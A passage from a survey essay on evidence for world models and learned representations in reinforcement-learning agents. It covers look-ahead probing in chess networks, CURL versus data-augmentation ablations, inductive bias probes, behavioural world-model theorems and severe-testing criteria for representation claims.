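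The most revealing square was the target of the third move, where the player would move a piece after the opponent's reply. Patching this square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce its probability p from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the target of the first move, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

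The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the target of the third move back to the target of the first. Removing this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network. A probe predicted the target of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

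This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move when it chooses the current one. But the puzzles were unusually complex, so the result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer sequences. Counting both players' moves, patching showed effects from the fifth move, and some information about the seventh was still detectable. In positions with two promising lines, changing squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it evaluates both. However, the effects depended heavily on the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues had found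 was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. The network may therefore use several specialised mechanisms instead of one general method of looking ahead.

The network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated, for each layer, which move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, patching and probing showed much the same signs of look-ahead as in solved ones. Many of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the later layers tended to favour safer play.

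To test whether this preference caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of a large set of puzzles in which it had previously abandoned the right move. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Random changes helped much less.

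These puzzles show that finding a mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict the network's behavior. A claim that an agent plays well because it looks ahead has to explain how the network makes its final choice, including the role of later layers that may override the look-ahead.

### Beyond the board

Sokoban and chess both have squares, fixed rules and a small set of possible moves, so it is easy to say what a plan would contain. Similar experiments in less orderly environments are still rare. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations of a model that guides a robot according to written instructions. Intervening along this direction made the model reason before acting. At the highest strength tested, it did so 100% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random vector of the same strength. In 40 real-world trials,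 an operator applied the intervention when the robot failed, and the robot recovered from 59.3% of the failures. But the intervention switched reasoning on and did not alter a stored route or map, so the result is little evidence of how the model represents its surroundings.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, August 2026) tested a more specific change, in a simulation without a grid. Liu and Chen trained a network to predict the motion of two colliding discs from noisy measurements of their positions and velocities. They then edited its 192 hidden activations once, along four directions, to indicate that one disc had a different velocity. Without new observations, the network's predictions for the next 12 steps followed the paths the discs would have taken with that velocity. The method met the researchers' preregistered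 standard for replication, which required success in at least two of three newly trained networks.

Edits to a disc's position failed the tests for specificity. The training data also included examples in which a disc's velocity suddenly changed, which may have made velocity easier to edit. This network only predicts motion and doesn't choose actions, so the experiment shows that a learned world model can use an edited velocity in its predictions, but not that an agent would use one to decide what to do.

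## Training experiments: is the representation what improves performance?

Editing a network's activations takes a lot of work. Most researchers who say they have improved an agent's representation instead add a training objective that should make the network represent its input better, and they credit the representation if the score rises. But a new training method usually changes several things at once, and any of them might have raised the score.

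### CURL, step by step

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) reasoned in *CURL* that an agent with a useful representation of the screen should need less experience to learn a task. They added a contrastive objective, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image and to tell them apart from copies of other images.

1. The program draws a batch of past observations from the agent's replay store, 512 at a time in the robot tasks. Each observation is a stack of consecutive frames.
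2. It cuts two random squares out of each observation, typically 84 by 84 pixels from an image of 100 by 100. Every frame in a stack gets the same cut, so movement stays visible.
3. The encoder, which is the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, converts the first square into a list q. A second encoder converts the other square into a list k. The second encoder's weights are a running average of the first's.
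4. The program compares each q with every k in the batch by computing qᵀWk, where W is a table of learned weights.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and W to reduce

loss = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ],

where k₊ comes from the same observation as q, and the sum runs over every k in the batch. In a made-up batch of three, suppose the matching pair scores 2 and the other two pairs score 0. The fraction is then e² / (e² + 2), or about 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If all three pairs scored the same, the loss would be 1.10.

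The reinforcement learning algorithm trains the same encoder at the same time, and in the robot tasks the two objectives have equal weight.

Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks such as walking or balancing a pole on a cart. After 100,000 steps, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a leading method that learns a world model. The gain in Atari was smaller, with a median score over 26 games of 17.5% of the human level, compared with 16.1% for the same agent without CURL. The researchers concluded that a contrastive objective was a better addition than training the network to reconstruct its input.

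However, CURL also feeds the randomly cropped images to the reinforcement learning algorithm, while the ordinary pixel-based agent in the robot tasks learned from unaltered ones. Cropping might help even without a contrastive objective, because it turns each stored experience into many slightly shifted versions with the same action and reward. The agent can then learn that the best action doesn't depend on exactly where things appear in the image.

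### Keeping the cropping and dropping the objective

Laskin, Lee and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, soon tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020). They removed the contrastive objective and trained agents on altered images (data augmentation) using the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives average scores after 100,000 steps, out of a maximum of about 1,000. All the agents use soft actor-critic (SAC).

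| Task | SAC, unaltered images | CURL | SAC, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin a block with a finger | 224 | 767 | 856 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 200 | 582 | 828 |
| Reach a target | 136 | 538 | 826 |
| Run (two-legged "cheetah") | 130 | 299 | 447 |
| Walk | 127 | 403 | 504 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 97 | 769 | 840 |

Altering the images was enough to beat CURL's average in all six tasks. In the last two, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The two methods also didn't always alter the images in the same way, so the table doesn't show that the contrastive objective did harm. But it removes the main reason to think the objective produced the gains.

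The result does not settle whether the agents' representations improved. An encoder trained by reward alone may well represent a robot better after seeing it in many positions. Laskin and colleagues present an attention map in which the agent trained on cropped images focuses on the robot's body, but such maps cannot establish what an agent has learned. The improvement may also be in the later layers, which may also be true of the Amidar agents trained with random openings.

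### A larger comparison

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, applied the same control to many more objectives. Some trained the agent to match altered copies of an image, as CURL does. Others trained it to reconstruct the image, identify the rotation applied to it, or predict the next state, the action or the reward. The agents trained on the same six robot tasks for 100,000 steps, with ten runs per method.

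No method with a single added objective, or with two combined by hand, did better overall than the two best methods that only altered images. Of 19 methods with added objectives, 11 failed to beat a simpler baseline that used only cropping. Some did worse than an agent trained on unaltered images. Li and colleagues concluded that, with equal data and image alteration, the added objectives brought no meaningful improvement.

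The other eight methods beat the simpler baseline, so some of the objectives helped. But choosing the image alteration more carefully improved performance at least as much. The researchers also searched automatically for the best weighted combination of objectives. When the search used all six tasks, the resulting agent performed slightly better than Laskin and colleagues' method but worse than DrQ, which averages value estimates over two altered copies of each image and has no added objective.

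On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, agents did not learn an effective policy from unaltered images. Cropping alone worked better than both CURL and one of the combinations the search found.

The conclusion from the robot tasks did not hold on Atari. Over seven games, with 20 runs of each method, altering the images made the basic agent worse. Most added objectives did not help either, but reconstructing the image clearly improved performance. Li and colleagues stress that no objective or alteration was best in every environment.

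### What matters in learning from pixels

In *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) made the robot tasks harder by playing unrelated videos in the background. An encoder that keeps everything in the image wastes capacity on the video. Their simple baseline trained SAC to also predict the next reward and the encoder's output at the next step. It often came close to more complicated methods, and sometimes beat them, without altering images or using a contrastive objective.

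The two predictions depend on each other. An encoder can predict its own next output perfectly by giving the same output for every image, but that output is useless to the agent. Predicting reward prevents this, because a constant output can't distinguish rewarding states from others. But reward doesn't reflect everything the agent needs to know. In Tomar and colleagues' example, a walking robot's reward depends only on its centre of mass, while choosing good movements requires the position and speed of every joint. Performance fell when a linear layer predicted reward from the encoder's output. They suggest that this forced the encoder to discard information that the reward didn't depend on.

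They also suggest why cropping worked. The robot always stood in the middle of the picture, so cropping removed background but never the robot. When they moved the robot to one side, the average score with cropping fell from 0.34 to 0.30 on a normalised scale, and when they zoomed out it fell to 0.23. They describe the loss as drastic, but the reported uncertainties are between 0.08 and 0.14, and the averages cover only two tasks. The explanation is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

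In the Atari experiments, SPR was one of the best methods. It trains an agent to predict its future internal states and also alters the agent's input images. Without altered images, SPR did about as well as the basic agent. The basic agent with altered images but no added prediction did worse than every other method in the comparison. Neither change explains SPR's success by itself, so a fair experiment needs four groups: neither change, each change alone, and both.

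### The evidence in 2026

The strongest recent case for added objectives comes from agents that learn many tasks at once. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents, MR.Q and Newt, on 200 tasks ranging from robot control to Atari. MR.Q trains its encoder to predict the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode will end, but does not use these predictions to plan. Newt learns a world model and plans with it.

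MR.Q learned faster than Newt, although the two reached similar final scores when trained on all 200 tasks together. MR.Q also adapted better to 28 new tasks, with an average normalised score of 0.13 before any practice and 0.62 after 200,000 steps, compared with 0.09 and 0.55 for Newt. Most of the experiments gave the agents positions and other measurements instead of images, so altered images can't explain these results.

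Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether MR.Q's predictions mattered by comparing it with TD3, the algorithm MR.Q builds on. MR.Q did better in three of four groups of tasks and about equally well in the fourth. But TD3 also lacks a separate encoder, so the difference might come from the predictions, the encoder's extra layers or both. A control like Li and colleagues' would keep the encoder and train it only through the ordinary value objective.

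TD3, which has neither the encoder nor the predictions, matched or beat Newt in all four groups and had much of MR.Q's advantage. Not all of MR.Q's lead over Newt is therefore evidence for better representations. The experiments on new tasks compared MR.Q only with Newt, so they also leave it unclear whether the representation is what transferred.

The researchers also found that, in one group of tasks, it took 89 independent directions to account for 95% of the variation in MR.Q's activations, compared with 21 for TD3. MR.Q also had fewer inactive units. These measurements suggest that MR.Q uses more of its network's capacity, but they don't show what the activations represent. A network could use many directions to encode details irrelevant to the task.

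Making the policy more tolerant of changes in the encoder's output can also improve generalisation. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that new backgrounds and characters shifted an encoder's activations mostly along directions in which they had already varied during training. Their method therefore adds random noise along those directions while the agent learns. On ProcGen, it beat Laskin and colleagues' image alteration in four of five games.

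This compares the method with an agent trained only on altered images, which is part of what Li and colleagues asked for. But the method adds no representation objective whose effect needs isolating, and Zelezetsky and colleagues say their goal is not to train an encoder that ignores visual changes. If their account is right, an agent can generalise better to new visuals because its policy copes with changes in the representation, even if the representation is no more stable.

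### Testing a network by what it extrapolates

A more direct way to evaluate a representation is to see how a network uses it on a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data allow others.

The experimenter first specifies the states that the network should have learned to track, such as positions on a game board. The next step is to give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a small number of labelled examples. The experimenter then records its answers on other inputs and repeats the procedure with many new sets of labels. If the network has organised its inputs by state, it should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, even if it has seen a label for only one of them.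 Two measures summarise the results:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

Both are necessary. A network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish any states.

This probe tests which information the network readily uses when trained further, which an ordinary probe does not. A poor result does not prove that the information is absent, because further training might find an easier way to fit a few examples than using it.

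In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small share of the true gravitational forces. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The transformer's force predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

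Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. A transformer trained on game records usually proposed legal moves, but it was no better than an untrained network at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect) and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. That is enough for predicting a legal move but not for a new task such as deciding which player has more pieces.

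In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the planetary result depended on design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on that network's input layer recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86.

Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from growing over long predictions. They also varied how many past positions the network received. With 100, the shape of the ellipse could be decoded from the network's activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With two, the force could be decoded almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less accurately. Two positions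 are enough in principle to predict the next one, because they show where the planet is and how it is moving.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to compute gravitational force, and that the same training task can lead to different internal solutions. It does not fully answer the original experiment. Liu and colleagues found the force with linear probes and did not test whether the network would extrapolate Newton's law from a few labelled forces. They also held the strength of the sun's gravity constant, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the earlier simulations varied the masses. Limiting the network to two positions also builds in a fact about Newtonian mechanics. The network that saw more positions made better long-range predictions, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the one that represented the orbit as an ellipse.

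These networks were trained to predict sequences, not by reinforcement learning, so their results can't be treated as findings about game-playing agents. But an experimenter could apply the same probe to an agent that plays Pong. They could label a few ordinary frames by whether the ball is in the upper half of the court, train the agent's network further on those labels, and then test it with the opponent's paddle frozen. If its answers matched the paddle's position instead of the ball's, the network would be more likely to use the paddle as a shortcut when learning a new task.

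### When the network has already learned from text

The question is different for language models, because reinforcement learning starts from a network already trained on enormous amounts of text. If the model's score then rises, reinforcement learning may have built a new ability or made the model use an existing one more often.

One control is to replace the reward with a meaningless one, as Shao and colleagues did in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with a mathematics model from the Qwen family. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on a standard test by about 29 percentage points, rewarding incorrect answers by about 24, and rewarding at random by about 21. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they could not have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues found that training had made the model more likely to write its reasoning as computer code, which it already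 did often. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers often failed to help models from other families.

Wu and colleagues replied later that year, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that some of the test problems were probably in the Qwen models' training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards consistently improved performance. Random rewards are a useful control, but the result can depend on both the model and the test.

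The other control gives the original model more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With a single attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, compared with 5% for the original. With 64 attempts at each, the original model solves about 96% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves 50%.

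In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when both had many. *ProRL*, an Nvidia study from the same year, found that longer training on more varied tasks could produce models that solved problems the original had failed at every attempt. This doesn't conclusively prove that the models gained a new ability, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

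These experiments used small models by the standards of 2026, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning adds in the largest current training runs. Both controls also measure only answers, and a model's scores could look the same whether it combined old representations in a new way or learned to choose reliably between methods it already had.

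## What can be proved about an agent from its behaviour

A single score reveals little about what an agent has learned, but succeeding at a wide range of goals is harder without knowing how the environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent reliably achieves many different goals, each with several steps, an observer can calculate from its choices how the environment responds to actions.

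The observer calculates the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Together, these probabilities are a world model, because they are enough to predict the results of any series of actions. The theorem challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no such model because the world is its own best model.

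### Goals, failure rate and depth

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent always sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent receives a goal along with the state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these in a fixed order, and a goal can also allow alternative sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

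No real agent achieves every goal, so the theorem compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds).

Suppose the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time. If δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

### Working out the probabilities from bets

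In the proof, the agent in effect faces a series of bets about one transition. Each bet covers a number of trials. In each trial the agent has to go to state s and take action a, and the trial is a hit if the agent lands in s′. The agent's first move commits it to one side of the bet, either at most k hits or more than k. The agent cannot influence whether a trial is a hit, so its only real decision is which side to take.

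Suppose the true probability of a hit is 0.3 and there are 10 trials. The observer raises k from 0 one step at a time and notes where the agent switches from preferring more than k hits to preferring at most k. A perfect agent prefers more than two hits (a 62% chance) to at most two (38%), but prefers at most three (65%) to more than three (35%). It therefore switches at k = 3, and dividing by the 10 trials gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely side if its chance is at least half that of the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

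Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model. The theorem guarantees that each estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where P is the true probability and n is the greatest depth at which the failure rate holds. Ten trials make a goal of depth 21, and 100 trials make one of depth 201. The table gives the largest possible error at these depths when the true probability is 0.5.

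| Failure rate δ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.158 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 201 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 21. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If a transition happens 1% of the time, the possible error in estimating its probability is slightly more than 1 percentage point at depth 201 with a failure rate of 0.1.

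Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained their agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them, but the procedure still worked fairly well. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600.

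However, these agents estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used the estimates to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that already has one. It did not test whether an agent without a built-in model, such as DQN, would learn one.

### Random choices, hidden states and single transitions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chose a side by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as possible, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser for these agents. At depth 201, with a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible error rises from 0.053 to 0.079.

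The theorem also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it. An agent can win these bets without knowing where it is. If it moves at random, it will eventually reach state s and take action a there, and the goals don't penalize delay, so only the first move requires any knowledge. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. For example, if all states look alike, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the transitions.

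This makes the original theorem less surprising than its title suggests. The proof relies on an agent that is good at comparing bets about transition probabilities, and shows that the agent's choices reveal those probabilities.

Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. The original bets each cover many possible sequences, since five hits in ten trials can occur in 252 orders. The new ones compare a run of hits with a run of misses. If the probability of a hit is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers to bet on three misses in a row (34%) over one hit (30%), but prefers one hit over four misses in a row (24%). Those two choices alone show that the probability of a hit is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

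In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider imperfect agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that such an agent's failure rate can't stay below any fixed level under 100% as goals get deeper. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 300 stages may do only 5% as well as possible on the whole task. Testing such an agent on deeper goals therefore doesn't necessarily yield a better model of its environment.

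Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. Their procedure offers the agent bets on that transition and works out which probabilities are compatible with its choices. If the true probability is among them, the procedure certifies the transition, and the error of its estimate is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With the same numbers as before, this gives 0.034 instead of 0.053. But the second term stays at 0.031 as the goals get deeper, so the original bound eventually becomes tighter.

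The procedure requires the true probability, so it can't reveal how an unknown environment works. But an auditor with a simulator can use it to find which parts of the environment the agent handles accurately. In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the writing task. These agents also planned with an explicit model, so the certificates showed where that model was accurate.

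### Agents that the theorem does not cover

Richens and colleagues also prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next step, an observer cannot use its choices to bound the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. For example, if every action in an environment has the same effect, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices carry no information about them.

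An agent trained on one game falls outside the theorem for a different reason. A Pong network receives only the screen, so nobody can give it a new goal, such as a bet on the ball's movement. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives how much an observer can learn from an agent with a single reward. If all possible environments with n states and m actions were equally likely beforehand, knowing the best policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transitions.

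The formula gives the number of bits needed to write down the policy. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. The formula doesn't apply directly to Pong, which is not a random draw from all possible environments, but the calculation illustrates how little a policy for one goal may reveal about its environment.

An observer can learn more from a DQN agent, because its network outputs values as well as choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute a world model from such values. If moves have predictable results, Q(s, a) equals the reward for arriving in the next state plus the discounted value of that state, so the observer can search for a state that satisfies this equation. However, in a maze with one reward at the exit, all states at the same distance from the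 exit have the same value, so the observer can't tell which of them an action leads to.

Adding goals in other places breaks these ties. In a simulated four-room environment, one goal was enough when the agent's moves were reliable. Letcher and colleagues used four goals when wind disturbed the agent and 20 when it sometimes teleported.

Letcher and colleagues also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated robot arm to certain positions. New policies trained entirely inside that model could make the arm reach chosen speeds almost as well as possible. The researchers suggest that the original agent had hidden abilities. But the new policies controlled the arm's speed, so the experiment shows that the agent's values contained useful information, not that the agent itself could have used it to control speed.

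### Whether the network contains the model

Even when agents meet its conditions, the theorem covers only what an observer can compute from their choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it proves that the policy encodes a world model, but does not prove that the agent uses one, for example to plan.

An agent could meet the theorem's conditions by following a table that lists the right move for every goal and every history. An observer could then calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's moves, even though the table contains no probabilities and the agent never calculates any. Whoever compiled the table would have needed information about those probabilities, so Richens and colleagues can reasonably equate learning such a policy with learning a model. But this doesn't establish what form the information takes once the agent has learned it.

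They also infer that the network's activations must encode the model, because the network computes its choices from them. This is true only of the activations across many runs. The observer has to offer the agent many bets and combine its choices, so no single set of activations has to contain a transition probability. The theorem therefore doesn't identify a representation, which has to be an internal state that the network uses. The kernels in the Sokoban network are more specific evidence, because researchers could see how the kernels use the effect of a push to extend a plan.

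Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is stricter, requiring an internal belief about the state of the environment and a mechanism that updates the belief as observations arrive. The theorem does not establish that an agent has either the belief or the mechanism.

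*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) tests how a PPO agent's value estimate responds when one feature of a state is changed at a time in the survival game Crafter. The estimates reflected that rewards run out, what each achievement requires, and what raises or lowers health. This method examines part of the network more directly than watching the agent play, and it gives better evidence. But PPO doesn't use its value estimate to pick an action, and the estimate could respond correctly to low health even if the network doesn't predict what any particular action will do.

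### Beliefs that behaviour leaves open

The theorem assumes that the rules stay the same and that the agent can reach every state. It therefore guarantees nothing about altered games, such as Pong with a frozen opponent, or about unreachable states like those in Amidar.

Richens and colleagues explain why an agent needs further knowledge when the rules change. When two features of an environment change together, as the ball and the opponent's paddle do in Pong, the same transition probabilities usually fit whether the first controls the second or the second controls the first. An agent could therefore achieve every goal without knowing which is true. The difference matters once an experimenter takes control of one of the features.

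In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can still predict in such cases. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It has learned exactly how often each leads to a good outcome, and how the outcomes relate to a patient's blood pressure, which is at one of two levels. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of these levels.

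Bellot and colleagues construct two models the AI might have learned. The table shows the share of good outcomes each model predicts, calculated from their equations.

| Patients and model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit all the observed data, and under both, B is the better choice for ordinary patients. Their predictions differ for patients whose blood pressure the second drug changes, because the data don't show how those patients would respond at the new level. An observer could watch the AI treat ordinary patients indefinitely and still not know what it would choose for patients on the second drug.

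Behaviour does narrow the possibilities. In this example, the AI could expect A to do better than B by at most 40 percentage points, or B to do better than A by at most 80. Without any observations, either figure could be 100. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a decision. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in training, and observations from several environments also help. But if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

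An observer who assumes that an agent is competent can also infer a false model of its environment. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would be good.

### Whether reliable prediction is enough

One response is that describing an agent as having representations is justified if the description reliably predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this kind of view about beliefs. In what he called the intentional stance, people predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears will behave as the climate changes, without requiring any knowledge of the bear's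 brain.

There is a good case for this view. People attribute beliefs to one another in much the same way, without examining anyone's brain. If a simple description keeps correctly predicting what a system does in new situations, it has captured something real about that system, whatever it is like inside. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent also mostly needs to know what it will do.

The world-model theorem strengthens the case by linking the model attributed to an agent to the agent's measured success. Earlier theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, show that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe them as maximising expected value under some set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues point out that such a description may fit even an agent that acts at random, so the description need not reflect the real environment.

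The main objection is that two mechanisms that have behaved alike in every test so far may behave differently in the next. The medical example proves this is possible, and Pong shows it matters in practice. The description "it knows where the ball is" predicts ordinary play well, whether the agent relies on the ball or on the opponent's paddle. But if the agent relies on the paddle, the prediction fails when the paddle freezes.

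A defender of the intentional stance can reply that the description was wrong, and that "it follows the opponent's paddle" predicts both results. On this view, the right description has to fit everything the system would do, including in tests nobody has run. This is a fair reply, but it makes a claim about representation much harder to establish by observation alone. Nobody can run every test, and Bellot and colleagues have shown that past behaviour may not determine the next result. Evidence from inside the network can help an experimenter choose which test to run. For instance, DQN and PPO solved the same maze with differently organised activations, which may indicate where their behaviour would diverge.

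No behavioural test could distinguish a network that plans with a world model from a gigantic table of the same moves. The difference doesn't matter for predicting their moves, but it does matter to someone who wants to repair or improve the system. Researchers were able to extend the Sokoban network's plans to larger boards because they had found the fading signal that limited those plans. The table would have no such signal to strengthen, so someone would have to work out the new moves for a larger board and add them.

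## Tests to require before accepting a claim

In ordinary play, a Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle can get much the same scores and probe results as one that follows the ball, so those results don't test whether an agent tracks the ball.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that results that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was almost certain to produce agreement anyway. In her account, a claim gains support by passing a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false.

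A claim can be probable without being well tested. Mayo gives the example of the Higgs particle, which physicists thought probably existed long before experiments tested that claim well in around 2012. Similarly, a researcher may have good reasons to expect that a strong agent tracks the ball without having tested whether it does.

Judging a test's severity requires knowing how likely the result would be if the claim were false. This is hard to work out because a claim can be false in many ways, and *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo's account includes no general way to do it. A partial solution is to name specific rival explanations and ask how an agent of each kind would do. Sticky actions are a severe test for ruling out an agent that replays a fixed sequence of moves, but an agent that follows the opponent's paddle would pass easily. Freezing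 the paddle is a severe test for ruling out the second kind of agent.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's idea to software that makes predictions about people or events. The hypothesis is that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to, and the paper designs a test that an algorithm predicting something else would probably fail.

### The least evidence for each claim

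The table applies the principle to the four claims that someone might make about a variable such as the ball's position.

| Claim | Least evidence | Controls | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: the activations carry the variable | A simple probe reads the variable in new games, including some where its usual correlates have changed | The same probe on the raw input, on an untrained network and with shuffled labels | States that differ in the variable produce identical activations |
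| Use: the network acts on it | Editing the variable in the activations changes the action in the way the new value requires | Random edits of the same size; checks that other variables stayed the same | The agent acts the same whatever the variable's value, with everything else unchanged |
| Generality: both continue in changed games | The probe, without retraining, and the edits still work across a stated range of changes | A benchmark agent or people who can play the changed games; changes that separate the variable from shortcuts | Within that range, the activations follow a shortcut, or stay correct but no longer guide the action correctly |
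| Dependence: the agent plays changed games well because of it | Good play in the changed games, which gets worse when the experimenter removes the variable from the activations | Removal of a similar amount of other information; the score of random play | The agent plays badly, or plays just as well after a confirmed removal |

Refuting presence is hard, because the failure of a linear probe refutes only the narrower claim that the variable is linearly decodable.

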